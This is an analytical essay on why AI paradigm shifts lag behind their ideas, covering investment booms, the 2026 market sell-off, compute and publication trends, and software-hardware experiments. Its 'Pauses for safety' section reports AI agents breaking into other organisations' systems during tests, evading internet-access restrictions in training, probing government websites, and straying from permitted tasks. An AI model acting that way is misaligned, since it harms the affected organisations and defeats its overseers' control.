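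They are still large enough to test an idea properly. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training DeepSeek's base model cost about $6 million. AMI Labs could pay for more than 150 training runs of that size, though much of its money will go on staff and smaller experiments. The Canadian programme that supported Hinton and LeCun after 2004 could pay for little more than meetings. Lack of money would therefore explain any future delay much less well than it explains the slow progress of neural networks.

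A new method also does not have to beat the largest models immediately. When Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the transformer already led at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a few seconds of work for a modern GPU. Researchers can compare two designs at several small scales, and if the gap widens, they have a reason to ask for more computing power. An idea that shows an advantage only in a very large network would be harder to recognise, and its supporters would have to persuade someone to fund an expensive experiment without that evidence.

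Companies also hope that AI will speed up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports a warning to investors that such research could improve the models' abilities faster than the company can develop safety measures.

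Anthropic's figure for code does not measure how much faster its research goes, because programmers can write a lot of code without discovering anything. AI help may also favour the dominant method at first, because companies will probably ask their models to improve the products they already sell, where a 1% gain can save a lot of money. But cheaper programming should help small groups too, because they can test an unusual design without a team of engineers.

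On balance, the boom has probably raised the chance of a moderate shift soon, to a new design that still runs on GPUs. It has helped more radical methods less, because they could make little use of most of the new chips, software and expertise.

### The boom of the 1980s

The expert-system boom was much smaller than the current one. Companies invested an estimated $1 billion in 1985, about 0.02% of American GDP. The four largest companies plan to spend the equivalent of over 2% in 2026, although some of that spending will be abroad. Expert systems were tools for specialists, and only about 7,000 Lisp machines existed by 1988. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

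A company that bought an expert-system shell had to fill it with rules and keep them up to date, and many gave up. A language model, by contrast, already contains a lot of general knowledge when a customer first uses it. Anthropic had over 11,900 customers that paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. It reports that existing customers increased their spending about ninefold. This growth would be unlikely if most customers had found the product useless, but some of it may come from experiments they will later abandon.

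Lisp machine makers and university laboratories suffered in the 1980s when DARPA cut its spending. Today's laboratories depend much less on government research grants and much more on lenders and shareholders. They also depend on one another. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) explains that Nvidia owns shares in AI companies and lends them money, which they use to buy its chips. If one large customer could not pay, several suppliers and lenders would lose money at once, whereas DARPA's cuts did not spread through the economy in this way.

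### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors began to lose confidence in October 2026. The S&P 500, the main American share index, reached a record on 6 October and then fell as interest rates rose and people questioned the cost of data centres. In the week ending 20 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 10%, its worst week since March 2020. Anthropic had just completed the largest share offering on record, which raised $81 billion according to the Wall Street Journal and $91 billion according to Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'*.

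At their lowest, Nvidia's shares were 48% below their peak. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) reports that by 1 December they had recovered to about 34% below it, and the S&P 500 had recovered to 5.3% below its record. Three days later, AI shares fell around the world on news that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. By then, OpenAI had lowered its latest fundraising goal from at least $30 billion to $20 billion.

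Lenders also became more cautious, which could matter more than share prices because so much of the construction depends on debt. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, yielded almost 18% in late November. Few companies could build a profitable data centre if they borrowed at that rate.

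These are signs of a possible bust, especially among the companies that build and rent out data centres, but they do not amount to an AI winter. At the end of October, the four largest companies' spending plans for 2026 were still nearly as high as they had been in July. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test because the companies will have made them after the sell-off.

A bust would have mixed effects on the next paradigm. The new laboratories rely on many of the same investors as the old ones and could run out of money first, since they have less to sell. But if the owners of the chips went bankrupt, university groups might be able to rent the chips cheaply for a few years, until they became obsolete.

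### Pauses for safety

AI companies paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI then suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in other tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

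OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. The Press Trust of India attributes it to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press connects it with agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks. That decision may have contributed to OpenAI's weak sales in October and November, though the Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blamed the reception of the next model, GPT-6.2.

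None of these pauses resulted from a shortage of chips or money, or from doubts about whether the method worked. They mainly affected the most capable models, especially those that could use tools. Researchers could still test small networks with new designs, so longer pauses of this kind might give other methods time to catch up. That advantage would end once one of those methods became capable enough to raise the same concerns.

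## Attempts to measure the lag across many breakthroughs

The history of each shift suggests a different mix of causes. A few researchers have instead compared many breakthroughs at once, which could reveal a pattern that is not visible in single cases.

### Algorithms and datasets

In his 2016 Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross examined six well-publicised advances. For each, he counted the years since the main algorithm was published and the years since the training data became available.

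| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Newspaper articles and other texts, read aloud | 3 |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | Text from web and news pages | 0 |
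| Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | Wikipedia and similar documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's object recognition, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Q-learning, a form of RL | 23 | A collection of over 50 games | 2 |
| Mean | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The means match his figures of "about eighteen years" and "less than three years". He suggested that datasets had been the limiting factor and that creating more of them might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

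However, Wissner-Gross dated algorithms and datasets by different rules. He dated each algorithm to an early publication rather than to the later variant the winning team used, but he dated several datasets to the version the team used. Watson's documents count as one year old because they were updated in 2010, although one source, Wikipedia, began in 2001. Google gathered its translation text in the same year as its result, so the gap of zero mostly reflects how fast Google could collect text. If he had dated algorithms by the version used, GoogLeNet's would also have a gap of zero, because its design was new in 2014.

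The essay gives no dates for hardware, but they would probably resemble the dates for data. When AlexNet won its contest, ImageNet was three years old, and graphics cards fast enough to train the network had been on sale for four years.

Choosing cases by publicity also leaves out datasets that led nowhere and algorithms that succeeded quickly. The transformer reverses the pattern, since the standard translation dataset was three years old when the design appeared.

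Other evidence on data is mixed. *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research* (Pramanick, Hou and colleagues, 2023) applied statistical methods for inferring causes to papers on language processing and concluded that tasks and methods drive research and datasets follow. Computer vision researcher Alexei Efros supports Wissner-Gross with the example of face detection. Three different algorithms did about equally well, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, and Efros attributes the breakthrough to adding pictures without faces to the training data.

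### Training compute since 1952

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and fitted a growth rate to each era.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months |
| 2010–2022, most systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4–9 months |
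| Late 2015–2022, largest systems | 16 | 9.9 months | 8–17 months |

Compute grows about 50-fold in a decade at the first rate and about two-million-fold at the second. The post-2010 rate is still slower than the doubling every three and a half months that OpenAI's researchers had estimated. Sevilla and colleagues think the earlier estimate mixed ordinary systems with a few enormous ones that companies began to train in late 2015. They admit that they first separated the two groups by intuition.

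The rate before 2010 is close to Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Most researchers therefore seem to have kept their budgets steady and used the extra speed of new chips. The fitted line reaches about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010, while AlexNet needed over 2,000 times as much. At the old rate, a typical milestone system would not have used that much until about 2030. AlexNet ran on gaming graphics cards, so by 2012 most researchers were using much less compute than they could have afforded. Nineteen systems are few for a trend of 58 years, but this unused compute fits the evidence that mistaken theories had discouraged researchers from training large networks.

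The figures cannot show whether the extra compute came before or after the results that convinced researchers. Sevilla and colleagues found a change in slope but no sudden jump, and got nearly the same results whether they started the new era in 2010 or 2012. The first ImageNet contest, the 2010 deep network for digit recognition and AlexNet all date from that period.

### Counting papers

Publication records show more directly what researchers worked on. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, counted words in abstracts from the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, an online preprint archive. Words such as "logic" and "rule" became less common, and "data", "network" and "performance" more common. Hao concluded that machine learning had displaced knowledge-based systems by the early 2000s and that neural networks rose from the early 2010s.

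The first date is about a decade later than in language research, where statistical methods were mainstream by about 1992. Hao notes that the archive's AI section began only in 1993 and holds a fraction of the field's work. Word counts are also ambiguous, because "network" appears in "Bayesian network" too.

Hao suggested that deep learning might soon decline, because a different technique had dominated each decade. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist she interviewed, expected the 2020s to be no different. But she listed symbolic AI for both the 1970s and the 1980s, and by 2025 the most common topic at leading conferences was large language models, which are deep neural networks.

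*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analysed 80,814 papers from five conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from under 4% in 2022 to 19% in 2025. Papers on reinforcement learning increased more evenly, from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. Their share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%, because the conferences accepted eight times as many papers in 2025 as in 2017.

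Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether publication counts give early warning of a surge. Their rule flagged topics that were new, growing fast, still fairly small and present at three or more of the conferences. Of the 71 topics it flagged in 2022, 19 (27%) at least tripled their annual number of papers by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all 223 topics. Unlike Wissner-Gross, they counted the topics that failed to take off. But total papers grew 2.3-fold over the same period, so a topic could triple its count by raising its share of all papers by only about a third.

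Whether a method looks dominant depends on how papers are counted. Khanbayov and Kurban gave the single label "large language models" to 447 of 4,547 papers (about 10%) from the 2025 meeting of ACL, the main conference on language processing. *LLLMs* (2025), which used a language model to classify papers, reports that 75% of ACL papers involved large language models by late 2024. If dominance means half of all papers, large language models were dominant by late 2024 on the second count but still not in 2025 on the first.

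Publication counts can also differ on whether a topic is growing. Khanbayov and Kurban show steady growth in papers on graph neural networks, which learn from linked data. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), an analysis of over 100,000 papers, describes the topic as flat or declining.

Another approach is to track where researchers publish. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) reports that specialists in language processing published about 80% of their papers at their own field's conferences until 2020, but 63% in 2025. The share at general machine learning conferences rose from 4% to 31%. The change is statistically significant whichever year from 2017 to 2022 is used to divide "before" from "after", which makes it more credible but does not date it, because a steady trend would produce a difference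 at any dividing year. The paper places the turning point between 2020 and 2022, which would mean that the move began before the investment boom.

### A lag of 3 years or 60

The lag for deep neural networks also depends on which events one chooses. The first two end dates in the table are AlexNet's victory and deep learning's takeover of the ImageNet contest. The last column uses 2018 because, according to Leech and colleagues, language researchers relied until then on complicated sequences of processing steps, many coded by hand.

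| Starting point | Lag to 2012 | Lag to 2014 | Lag to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958: Rosenblatt presents the perceptron | 54 | 56 | 60 |
| 1970: Linnainmaa describes backpropagation | 42 | 44 | 48 |
| 1980: Fukushima builds a forerunner of the convolutional network | 32 | 34 | 38 |
| 1986: Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publish backpropagation | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| 1989: LeCun trains a convolutional network with backpropagation | 23 | 25 | 29 |
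| 1991: Schmidhuber's group has published many of its main ideas | 21 | 23 | 27 |
| 2009: ImageNet and fast enough graphics cards both exist | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The 1980 date comes from course notes from UOIT, a Canadian university, and the 1991 date from *Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber's (2019) account of his own group's work.

All of these start dates are defensible, but each measures a different delay. Counting from 1958 measures how long a broad idea took to succeed, including the years when nobody could train hidden units. Counting from 1989 measures the delay for a method that already worked on small images. Counting from 2009 includes only the time after the main material obstacles were gone, so it is the fairest measure of researchers' slowness. Wissner-Gross's figure of 25 years for object recognition runs from 1989 to 2014.

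### Why these data cannot identify a cause

Compute, data and money all increased over the same decades, and each made the others more useful. Pitkaranta (2025), in *Why are we living the age of AI applications right now?*, credits today's AI applications to chips, the web, smartphones, cloud computing and research together. All of these came before the applications, but that does not show which were necessary or which arrived last.

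The same problem affects estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the effects of growing compute budgets can be mistaken for a steady stream of inventions.

These studies also leave out most failures. Wissner-Gross's table includes only cases where everything needed was eventually in place, so whichever ingredient arrived last tends to look decisive. Ideas that failed because no suitable machine existed, which are the subject of Hooker's argument, may have left few papers to count.

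AI has had only about six candidate paradigm shifts since the 1950s, and there are at least five possible explanations for their timing: hardware, inertia, hype, missing data and missing ideas. A formula with one weight for each explanation and a constant has six adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any six lags exactly, even if the explanations are wrong. The shifts also depend on one another. For example, the transformer built on the success of AlexNet.

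### Running old programs on new machines

Experiments can separate some of these causes. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested programs that look for true or false values satisfying a logical formula. They ran old and new programs on old and new computers, using the same 200 problems and allowing 15 minutes for each. The table shows how many problems the best program in each group solved.

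| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Programs from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

New hardware alone added 20 problems to the total for the old program on the old computer, and new software alone added 33. Together they added 122, so more than half of the gain needed both.

One way to divide such a gain is to use Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. In this example, software gets credit for 67.5 problems and hardware for 54.5. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses this method to divide progress on ImageNet among algorithms, compute and data. The method is a reasonable way to share credit, but it cannot show which improvement the field was waiting for in a particular year.

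In a similar experiment on neural networks, a programmer in 2022 recreated LeCun's 1989 digit reader and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, compared with three days originally. The original images were lost, so the programmer used similar ones. The recreated network got 82 of about 2,000 test digits wrong. Modern training techniques alone cut this to 32 errors, seven times as much data alone cut it to 54, and the two together cut it to 24. Missing ideas therefore mattered more than missing data for this small network. But the run with more data processed 30 times as many examples, which would have taken about three months in 1989.

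Chess programmers have also tested modern programs on old hardware. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish can play as well on a 1994 personal computer as Deep Blue did on a supercomputer in 1997. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the gain from better programs at two to three orders of magnitude in compute. Neural-network chess programs lose more of their strength on slow machines, which is consistent with Moravec's view that learning needs faster computers than hand-written rules do.

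Such tests show that an old computer could have run a new program, but not that anyone could have invented the program on it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the original experiments for 36 techniques found in two recent families of language models. About half needed no more than training GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would have taken about 15 months on AlexNet's two graphics cards. In 2012, a group with ten such machines could have run them in about six weeks. The true totals were higher, because Barnett could count only published experiments, and failed attempts rarely appear in papers.

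A better study would also choose its cases by a rule. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* took 113 groups of algorithms from computer science textbooks and traced every improvement since the 1940s. According to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), 30–43% of the algorithms improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, while many others stagnated. Textbooks leave out forgotten methods, so a study of AI would do better to sample old conference proceedings, and to fix its start and end dates before looking at the results.

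For deep learning, researchers could train networks using every combination of 1998 or 2012 methods, a small or large dataset, and a 1998 or 2012 compute budget, tuning all eight equally carefully. The results would show when deep learning could first have worked convincingly, and so how many years of the lag might be due to inertia or a lack of money. To distinguish between those two causes, historians would need rejected papers and grant applications from the same years, sorted by method.
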